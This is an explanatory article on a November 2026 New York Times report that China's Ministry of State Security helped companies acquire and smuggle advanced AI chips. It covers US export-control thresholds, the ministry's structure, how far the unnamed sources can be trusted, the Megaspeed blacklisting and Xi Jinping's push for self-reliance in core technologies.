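# China's Ministry of State Security and the acquisition of advanced AI chips: the November 2026 report

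## AI chips, the US export controls and China's Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and security agency. On 21 November 2026, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes of The New York Times reported that the ministry had spent at least two years secretly helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. According to the summary of their article in Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, leads the effort, which includes gathering intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

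Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. For most of that time, officials have treated refusal as the default.

### What an AI chip does and who makes it

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To predict the next word of a text, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. The basic step, called multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). An ordinary computer processor has a few dozen versatile cores, while an AI chip has thousands of smaller, less versatile units that all do multiply-accumulate at once. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which firms first built for video games, where drawing a scene takes the same sort of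 arithmetic.

Training a model means running text through it, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the whole run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used, can in theory do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Meta got around 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, and that many would take about ten weeks.

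Memory is the other reason for using many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them at that precision requires eleven chips. The chips have to split the same calculation and keep exchanging intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. This is why the first version of the US controls set a limit on connection speed as well as arithmetic speed.

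Very few firms can supply such hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers use and the software for programming them, but it owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's processors and those of rivals such as AMD. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei designs AI chips in China, but US rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and it has since had to rely mainly on Chinese factories that lack ASML's most advanced machines.

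This concentration gives Washington its leverage. It also creates a legal problem, because a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may never enter the United States. The US addresses this with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export controls on chips. It announced the first of these controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and the part on AI chips took effect two weeks later. BIS added advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, to the Commerce Control List, the US register of goods whose export may need a licence. It also wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and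 one for supercomputers. From then on, firms needed a licence to export these chips to China, re-export them there from a third country, or transfer them to another party inside China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls on military, intelligence and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also said China was using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and AI surveillance tools to track its citizens. BIS presented no evidence for much of this. Its most concrete support was a set of earlier decisions to put Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a US register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. Four of those organisations had ties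 to supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

The licence requirement depends on the chip and the country, so it covers a Chinese online retailer as well as an army laboratory. BIS did not limit the rule to military users because it argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell what a given item is for. Under that policy, the state removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. The rule's breadth is a large part of why the controls matter commercially, and it means that evidence of smuggling is not by itself evidence of military use.

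The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consulted its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry, before issuing the 2022 rule, but it invited public comments only afterward. BIS answered 43 public comments in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that widened the controls a year later. Some commenters wanted longer notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. BIS acknowledged a concern about unilateral US controls but kept them.

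The 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November that year, closed a gap that Nvidia had openly used. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more for arithmetic and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia lowered the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800, with their AI arithmetic essentially unchanged. BIS removed the connection test, so a chip's arithmetic score alone could make a licence necessary.

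The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the 2022 license requirement for chips beyond China to several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while exempting close partners. Officials would presume approval for most of the added countries, but presume denial for Macau and Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China).

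From November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also needed a licence for chips it meant to use elsewhere. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in a third country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this left companies unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied, and that BIS issued guidance confirming that it did.

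None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting time on chips that a foreign firm owned and kept abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with this gap.

### How the performance threshold works

The score that decides whether a chip needs a licence has the name total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

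TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication, and it stops a maker from scoring lower merely by quoting speed at a different precision. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts.

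Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The 16-bit figure of about 990 trillion gives almost the same score. Nvidia's publicity may list a speed twice as high, but that speed assumes sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS uses the speed for dense matrices, where the chip does every multiplication.

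| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 49% |

The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip until the H100 replaced it, and its score suggests that BIS set the original threshold just below it. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The H20's score is less than a sixth of the H100's, and a lower tier of the same rule explains the exact number.

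To stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts with advanced transistors. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence on the same terms as an H100 if its density is at least 5.92. Below that, data-centre chips fall into the lower tier if they have a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 stays out of the lower tier because its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400 and its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia almost certainly designed it to stay below these limits.

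TPP measures only arithmetic performance, which is a weakness when a chip is used to run a trained model. To generate each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read from memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it is much better at this work than its TPP implies. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly that it also needed a licence to export the H20, without changing the threshold.

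The 4,800 threshold has stayed the same while much else in the controls has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reproduces the chip entry in full, with the same figure and formula. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a date in that entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, lists no change to the threshold under the November 2026 rule.

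The threshold determines whether a chip needs a licence, and a separate review policy determines how officials treat the application. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing.

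### The Ministry of State Security

China's government founded the MSS on 1 July 1983 by merging the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, which had run foreign intelligence, with the counter-espionage side of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The first minister, Ling Yun, came from the police ministry. The merger explains why the MSS has such a broad role today. It recruits agents abroad and breaks into foreign computer networks, but it also hunts spies at home, watches for threats to the party's rule, and has police powers to detain suspects. Its work covers that of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and much of the FBI's.

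The Ministry of State Security is formally part of the State Council, China's cabinet, but in practice it answers to two Communist Party bodies, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission and the Central National Security Commission. Xi Jinping chairs the second.

The MSS does much of its work outside Beijing, through a department or bureau in each province and city bureaus below it. The Shandong department, for example, commands bureaus in Jinan and Qingdao. These offices run operations both abroad and at home. In November 2021 a federal jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu department, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets from aviation companies. In a 2018 indictment, which no court has tested at trial, US prosecutors alleged that two hackers had worked with the ministry's bureau in Tianjin. When a source attributes an act to "the MSS", the people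 behind it may therefore belong to a provincial office, and the attribution alone does not establish how closely Beijing directed them.

Accounts agree that the ministry has grown under Xi, who took power in 2012, though the figures are poor. *Woman Who Targeted Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Recruited* (2026), a short ChinaTechNews.com digest of a press report, states that the ministry took over more of China's espionage after Washington and Beijing agreed in 2015 to curb cyber operations. The digest also describes a bigger budget, aggressive recruiting and the use of AI to choose and profile targets. An article in The Japan Times gives an example of this use of AI, based on internal memos that The New York Times obtained. During the pandemic, Chinese intelligence officers asked contractors for a program that would compile instant dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district,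 using cameras, car number plates and phone data.

According to one claim in the digest, the ministry is many times the size of the CIA. That may be right, but China publishes no headcount, and outside estimates range from 110,000 employees, by the researcher Alex Joske, to 800,000, an FBI estimate reported by the historian Calder Walton. The comparison is also uneven because the Chinese total includes domestic security staff, whose American counterparts do not work for the CIA.

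Chen Yixin became minister on 30 October 2022, a week after a party congress gave Xi a third term as leader and about three weeks after Washington announced the chip controls. The timing fits the political calendar, and there is no sign that the controls influenced the choice. His predecessor, Chen Wenqing, joined the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, and took charge of the commission that oversees the police, courts and state security. Chen Yixin is from Zhejiang, the province Xi ran from 2002 to 2007. He made his career there as a party official, then led the party in the city of Wuhan and later served as secretary-general of that same commission. He came to the ministry as a political manager whom Xi had reason to know, and he has since written publicly about technology as a matter of state security.

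China's military intelligence is separate from the MSS. The People's Liberation Army has its own intelligence bureau and cyber forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces. The two services have at times done similar work. Before the 2015 agreement, American complaints about the theft of commercial secrets centred on army hackers, and in 2014 US prosecutors charged five army officers with breaking into American companies. Under the export controls, every buyer in China needs the same licence, whichever service, if either, is behind the purchase. But a tender or shipment traced to an army institute shows only that the army wanted chips, not whether the MSS had any part in getting them.

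## What the 21 November report says and what it rests on

The report by Buckley and Barnes contained previously unpublished details, as *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026) notes on the Pakistani site Paktechstan. Most of those details come from unnamed officials. Two fairly full accounts followed on 22 November: *NYT: Çin'in casusları Nvidia skandalından yıllar önce yapay zeka çiplerini hedef aldı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026), from Turkey's state news agency, and *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

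### The claims

The effort has run for at least two years, so it began no later than November 2024. Faisal's headline calls it a "two-year campaign", which wrongly suggests that its start date is known and that it has ended.

Chen created a working team for the effort, and it reports directly to him. A team under the minister would mean that the ministry's leadership wanted the chips and organised the work, whereas a provincial officer who helped a local company buy chips might be acting on local initiative. Neither Anadolu nor Newtalk gives the team's name, size, budget or founding date. The team may run operations itself or mostly pass requests to other parts of the ministry.

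One of the team's two jobs is to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, according to *China's spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency PTI carried by Nagaland Post. Acquiring chips doesn't have to involve smuggling, which means moving them in breach of US law, usually with false paperwork. For most of the past two years, Chinese companies also had lawful options, such as renting chips abroad or, at first, buying the H20. Newtalk's 陳 keeps the distinction, writing that the team helps companies acquire and even smuggle chips.

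These accounts also do not explain what the help consists of. An intelligence service could lend a buyer money or a front company, which would make the ministry a partner in the deal. It could also do much less, such as warning a trader that investigators were watching a certain supplier, which might leave no trace in shipping records.

The other job is to collect intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. This information is useful to Chinese chipmakers and to officials trying to predict the next US restriction. It would also help with the first job by showing which distributors hold stock and how carefully they check their customers, and therefore where to try to buy.

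Anadolu Ajansı adds that the team was assigned to support "counter-blockade" work, the Chinese official term for overcoming foreign technology restrictions. Chen used the term in a party journal article in April 2026, alongside calls for more AI innovation and industrial development at home. The term also covers a Chinese laboratory designing a replacement for an Nvidia chip, so the assignment alone does not establish that anyone ordered smuggling.

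### Who stands behind each claim

The unnamed sources are serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, according to PTI, Newtalk and Paktechstan. Anadolu Ajansı instead refers to officials of the sector, which would suggest people in the chip industry, but this appears to be a mistake. The report's other sources are Chinese publications and Alex Joske, the researcher whose estimate of the ministry's size appears above.

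| Claim | Source of the claim | Other support in the coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The effort is at least two years old | Unnamed officials | None |
| Chen created a team that reports directly to him | Unnamed officials | None |
| The team helps companies acquire and smuggle chips | Unnamed officials | None for the ministry's part |
| The team collects intelligence on the chip industry | Unnamed officials | Joske, on the ministry's methods in general |
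| The team's assignment is counter-blockade work | The report; the coverage does not specify who said it | Chen's April article uses the term, without mentioning a team |
| AI rivalry with the United States is a top priority for the ministry | Joske | Chen's published articles |

Chen's articles are the only evidence here that an outsider can check, and they support the claims about motive much better than the claims about conduct. They show that the minister regards foreign technology restrictions as his agency's business, but the accounts quote nothing from them about a working team, buying chips through intermediaries, or the party commission that coordinates China's wider push for technological self-reliance. Newtalk also reports that the ministry revised its goals this year to include overcoming Western restrictions and obtaining key technologies, but does not make clear whether the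 revised goals are public.

Joske directs the security practice at the consultancy Garnaut Global and has written a book on the ministry's influence operations. Anadolu Ajansı quotes him, in Turkish translation, as saying he thinks Chen is signalling to the party leadership and to his own organisation that the ministry has made AI competition with the United States a long-term matter of the highest priority. The phrase "top priority" comes from this assessment, but Joske is interpreting what Chen writes and does, and he is discussing the AI rivalry as a whole, of which chips are one part. The officials make the more modest claim, in the PTI and Paktechstan accounts, that the ministry has made acquiring chips and studying the industry "a priority".

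A minister who writes for party journals is partly writing for his superiors. Xi Jinping has made technology a test of loyalty and competence, so a security chief may gain money and influence for his agency by presenting it as essential to China's technology goals. Chen's signals are therefore good evidence of how he wants the leadership to see the ministry, but weaker evidence of how many officers work on chips or whether chips take priority over hunting spies and protecting the party's rule.

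Joske also told the paper that the ministry is skilled at using commercial cover and is content to use people as sources without telling them whom they are working for. If he is right, a trader could have worked for Chinese intelligence and still sincerely deny any dealings with it. This makes the report's central claim harder to prove or disprove, because the people nearest to a shipment may not know whom they were working for.

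### What the coverage leaves out

The accounts by Anadolu and Newtalk do not give the number of chips the team obtained, name any company it helped, or trace any shipment from a seller to the team. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the ministry's help accounts for a large share of the restricted chips in China or only a small number.

The coverage names one company, Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and gave Chinese companies access to them through data centres abroad. US officials allege that one of its executives, Alice Huang, worked with Chinese intelligence to gather information on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China rejects the accusation, and Newtalk notes that she had not replied to the paper's request for comment. Neither Newtalk nor Anadolu reports that Chen's team helped Megaspeed obtain chips.

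PTI also combines the 21 November report with one that The New York Times published the day before, which rests on different evidence. The earlier report drew on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. It described extensive but mostly indirect links between companies associated with Alice Huang's family and state-owned contractors that supply the Chinese military. According to Nagaland Post, about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had passed through companies connected with her family or business associates and had paid for projects that included data centres with Nvidia chips. The research did not establish that the military had used the data centres' computing power, and it does not document the working team at the ministry.

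### How far to trust the unnamed officials

There are good reasons to take the officials seriously. Buckley has reported on China for many years, and Barnes covers the US intelligence agencies. The Times requires at least one editor to know who an unnamed source is. The officials also work for governments on three continents, with different interests. Several Asian and European countries sell a great deal to China and have resented American pressure to restrict that trade, so their officials have less reason than American ones to exaggerate the case for export controls.

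But people in different countries can all be repeating the same information. Allied services share intelligence, and a European official may have learned of Chen's team from an American briefing, or an American official from a European one. In February 2003 the US government told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, citing several sources. A presidential commission later found that virtually all the intelligence on those laboratories had come from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Times acknowledged in 2004 that some of its reporting on Iraq had relied on exiles whose stories US officials were eager to confirm.

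The comparison shows why the number of countries matters less than the number of independent sources of the information, though it does not imply that anyone invented the ministry's team. It is unclear from the coverage how many officials spoke, whether any of them had seen the underlying intelligence, or how many supported each claim. All of them may have described the team, or one may have done so while the rest spoke generally about China's demand for chips. Former officials may also know how an effort began without knowing whether it still runs in the same form.

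Some of the officials may also have wanted to influence policy. The report appeared at the end of the week in which the Chinese, Russian and US leaders met in Shenzhen. President Trump was also discussing with Beijing which chips the United States might sell, according to a question at a Chinese government briefing reported in 第一财经's *特朗普称只想向中国出售相对落后的芯片，外交部回应* (2026). An official who opposed such sales had good reason to talk to reporters that month. This motive is only an inference from the timing, and an official who had it could still be telling the truth, but it would affect which facts reached the paper.

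The two jobs are also not equally plausible at the outset. The MSS routinely collects intelligence on foreign industries, as Xu Yanjun's conviction over aviation secrets showed, and it would be surprising if the ministry had ignored the industry on which China's AI companies most depend. The claim that it collected intelligence on that industry is therefore easy to accept on fairly thin evidence.

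The claim that the ministry helps companies smuggle chips is a bigger one, because smuggling can thrive without an intelligence service. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Such trade records are strong evidence of diversion, but middlemen seeking profit would explain them as well as an order from Beijing would. In one US smuggling case, a marketing executive allegedly told a business partner in March 2024 that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers was "lucrative", with millions to be made, according to Fortune (2026). The state could also be helping profit-seeking traders, since an intelligence service might find it easiest to assist people already in the business. The report's smuggling claim is therefore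 credible, but it lacks a documented case of the ministry giving such help.

### US charges and the blacklisting of Megaspeed

*中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈*, an article in Taiwan's Short News (范, 2026), reports that no public indictment or press release from the US Justice Department names the MSS as a defendant in a chip-smuggling case or describes it as directing a deal. This includes a case that New York prosecutors announced in March 2026, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks. In a joint statement on Megaspeed on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The statement confirms a criminal investigation of the company but does not mention the ministry or China.

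Prosecutors have named the ministry in other kinds of case, including the aviation one, so they are willing to do so when they have evidence they can use in public. Their silence in chip-smuggling cases is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because those cases might look much the same whether or not the ministry was involved. In an economic espionage case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, whereas in an export case they must prove that the defendant deliberately sent controlled goods without a licence. They don't have to show who in Beijing wanted the goods, and raising the matter could force their own government to expose a secret source.

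On 23 November, two days after the report appeared, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Fox Business). The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were, or would become, involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. That stated reason is not an endorsement of the report, although the timing may make the listing look like one. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com.

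Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. A committee of officials from several departments decides which companies to list, and it needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a risk. No court has weighed the evidence, and the stated reason for the listings does not involve the MSS.

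No public charges had been brought in the Megaspeed matter by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker also says the Justice Department has not confirmed an investigation, but the joint statement shows that this claim is wrong.

### China's response

PTI's account of the report quotes China rejecting espionage allegations as "pure fabrication", but that denial concerns Alice Huang rather than the report. The Foreign Ministry had been rejecting the allegations about her for weeks. On 30 October it called an earlier Times report about her groundless and a smear against China, according to Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report alleging Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia CEO* (2026). On 9 November the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the talk of a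 "Chinese spy" in similar terms. A reporter then asked whether this meant the ministry denied she worked for Chinese intelligence. Guo repeated the same sentence, as 孟 (2026) recorded in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*.

Guo's next briefing after the 21 November report was on Monday 23 November. When asked about Trump's remarks on chip sales, Guo replied that China had already made its position on US export controls clear. The next day, an Agence France-Presse reporter asked about the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Guo answered that China had stated its position on the issue more than once and there was nothing to add. No one at that second briefing asked about Chen's team, according to the transcript from China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 24, 2026* (2026). Guo's statements on espionage therefore concern one woman's alleged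 role and neither confirm nor deny that the MSS has a team working to obtain chips.

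## Xi Jinping's push for core technologies and the ministry's part in it

Chinese officials have not publicly discussed Chen's alleged team, but they have written at length about the aim it supposedly serves. Xi has argued for more than a decade that China must master certain technologies itself because other countries can withhold them. According to Newtalk's 陳, the 21 November report describes the ministry's effort as part of that campaign.

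### The argument about core technologies

Xi made the case in detail on 19 April 2016, at a meeting on cybersecurity and the internet. He warned that an internet company that depends on foreign components is like a house built on someone else's foundations. He also said that China could not get core technology by trading market access for it or by buying it, in a passage that 华中科技大学党委宣传部 (2026), the propaganda department of a university in Wuhan, reprinted in a study pack. The remark about market access referred to a policy dating from the 1980s, under which China let foreign manufacturers in on the understanding that their Chinese partners would learn from them. In Xi's view, the partners had not learned the core technology.

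Xi's doctrine had a place for buying foreign products from the start, and he did not call for China to shut itself off. In the same speech he sorted technologies into those China could import if it kept them secure, those it could import and improve on, those it could develop with others, and those it had to create alone. He also said that Chinese engineers could measure the gap only by testing themselves against the best.

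The argument became urgent on 16 April 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its business within weeks. Washington lifted the ban in July in return for a large fine, but the episode had shown how quickly a foreign government could halt a big Chinese company. On 28 May, Xi told China's leading scientists and engineers that key core technologies cannot be asked for, bought or begged for (要不来、买不来、讨不来), a line officials have repeated ever since.

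Xi's saying is about the ability to make things and, read literally, is an argument against relying on covert purchases. A company that smuggles in a thousand H100s can train a model with them, but it still cannot make an H100, and it will have to smuggle again when the next generation comes out.

In April 2025 Xi applied the doctrine to AI at a Politburo study session, where he called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. The university's study pack quotes him calling there for a "new-type whole-nation system". In such a system, the state directs money, laboratories and companies towards a goal that the market would reach too slowly or not at all.

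### Chokeholds and blockades

A chokehold technology is one that China needs and other countries can withhold. The Chinese phrase, *qia bozi*, means to seize someone by the neck. It became common in 2018, when Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a series on 35 technologies that China could not yet supply for itself, including lithography machines and chips. At their annual economic policy meeting at the end of 2020, China's leaders promised to solve chokehold problems as soon as possible.

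"Blockade" is a much older word in Communist Party language. The party's armies lived under Nationalist economic blockades in the 1930s and 1940s. In August 1949, Mao Zedong dared the United States to blockade China for eight or ten years, writing that China would have solved all its problems by then. Western governments restricted exports to China through much of the Cold War. Calling chip controls a blockade places them in this history and presents them as a kind of hostile act that the party has outlasted before.

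The ministry now formally lists "counter-blockade" (反封锁) among its duties. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, names six struggles: against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. In 2024 his usual list had only the first five. The addition is probably the basis for 陳's report that the ministry revised its goals this year.

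### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to direct national technology policy. Under the published reorganisation plan, the commission sets strategy, chooses major research projects, directs the national laboratories and coordinates civilian research with military research. The plan also made the Ministry of Science and Technology the commission's working office, so the ministry, which once shaped policy, now largely prepares and carries out the commission's decisions.

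The commission is led by Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice-premier and Xi's former chief of staff. He is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and outranks ministers in both party and government. According to 陳, the commission coordinates ministries, companies and research institutes. It has less direct control over companies than over ministries. The party appoints the leaders of large state-owned firms. A private company such as ByteDance needs permits from ministries and may want subsidies or state contracts, so it has good reason to comply with a request that has no legal force.

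The party has not published the commission's budget or plans, as Anadolu Ajansı notes. It has not published a full list of members either, so it is unclear whether Chen is one. The accounts of the 21 November report do not describe any instruction from Ding's commission to Chen's team. The commission may have asked the ministry for help with chips, or it may have set a goal and let each ministry decide how to meet it. Chen may also have volunteered. The ministry answers to two other party commissions, and either could have approved such work without Ding's commission.

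Ding's public appearances at least show that he thinks the country is short of computing power. In May 2026 he inspected energy and computing sites in and around Beijing and called computing power an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to a Xinhua report that 陳 cites.

Xi then visited a development zone in Ulanqab on 16 October. The city is on the Inner Mongolian grassland and has cheap wind power and a cold climate. Huawei and ByteDance have set up there, and the city had 190,000 petaflops of computing power by August, according to Xinhua. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) That would equal about 190,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but Xinhua does not specify this or identify the chips.

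According to the 21 November report, Xi invoked the Long March that month at an AI data centre under construction, very probably on this trip. The Long March was the Red Army's retreat across China from 1934 to 1936, which killed most of those who set out and which the party remembers as the ordeal that made its later victory possible. October 2026 was the 90th anniversary of its end, which made it an obvious comparison. Xi had also called for a "new Long March" in May 2019, days after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that he toured an exhibition hall, talked to project managers and technicians, and told officials to finish the remaining projects on time. CCTV's report did not mention the Long March. If he did make the remark, it suggests that he expects the effort to be long and costly, but it doesn't indicate where the chips are to come from.

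### What Chen's articles commit the ministry to

Chen's 2025 article is the earlier of the two most relevant to the rivalry over technology. In two sentences that Anadolu quotes in Turkish, Chen wrote that some countries were trying everything to strangle China in critical technologies, and that competition between the great powers had reached something like close combat. Chen describes a threat in these sentences but does not give the ministry a task.

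The April 2026 article goes further. It appeared in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, on 15 April, China's National Security Education Day. Chen repeats the image of "close-quarters combat" and calls the current phase of the technology contest the most critical. He points to the use of AI in the war on Iran to choose targets and support commanders, then discusses each of the six struggles. The propaganda department of the Party committee at Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprints the Chinese text of the passage on blockades.

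The first half of this single long sentence calls for progress in AI research, industry and applications, for work on chokehold technologies, and for solving the problem of things that cannot be asked for, bought or begged for. The second half lists ordinary duties for a security service: assessing the risks of frontier technology, giving special protection to China's most important projects, and guarding against foreign theft of Chinese technology. The work in the first half would normally fall to laboratories and companies, and Chen does not explain what intelligence officers are to do about it.

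Because of that gap, an officer could read the first half as permission to collect foreign chip designs or help a company that needs hardware, or as a reason to vet researchers and leave the engineering to engineers. Chen does not mention purchases abroad, intermediaries or smuggling. He refers to export controls only in the passage on espionage, where he wants China to improve its own.

According to Table.Media's *National security* (2026), the party generally treats what appears in *Qiushi* as a political guideline. Officials learn from such guidelines what their superiors value and what to emphasise in their own plans and budget requests. An order to run a covert operation would go in a classified document to the few people who needed it. The article is therefore not an order to smuggle, but the lack of such an order in a public magazine is no evidence that Chen did not give one elsewhere.

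In a third article, from September 2026, Chen ties the controls more closely to his ministry's concerns. He writes that AI is now the main arena of global technological competition (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). According to the financial site JRJ, he lists six risks that AI poses to China, including foreign entity lists and technology controls that keep other countries from importing advanced equipment. Another is the new ability of American models to find software flaws and automate attacks. He names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber and describes a contest of "AI against AI". If Chen believes this, he has his own reason to want more computing power in China, because his officers would have to defend Chinese networks against such models and would presumably like to use comparable ones.

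### Replacing foreign chips and obtaining them

China can get around the controls by making its own chips or by obtaining foreign ones. Making its own means designing processors, manufacturing them in quantity, producing the memory that sits beside them and persuading developers to rewrite software built for Nvidia. This takes years but would end China's dependence on foreign chips. Licensed purchases, rentals abroad and smuggling provide computing power within months but do not reduce that dependence.

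The two also help each other. Engineers can take foreign processors apart to study them, and they need only a handful. Chinese labs that train good models on Nvidia hardware keep their staff and customers, which preserves a large Chinese AI industry to buy Huawei's chips when they improve. But every Nvidia chip that arrives also takes a possible sale from a Chinese supplier and keeps programmers used to Nvidia's software.

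Replacement is well under way in data centres that the state controls. A manager at a China Unicom centre in Langfang, near Beijing, told Xinhua in August 2026 that the centre met its business needs entirely with Chinese computing power. A private project nearby, with a planned investment of 26.2 billion yuan, will install only Chinese equipment. An entrepreneur in the city praised the low price of Chinese computing power and the vouchers that help pay for it. Xinhua reported in July that a national supercomputing network hub in Zhengzhou runs on tens of thousands of Chinese accelerator cards.

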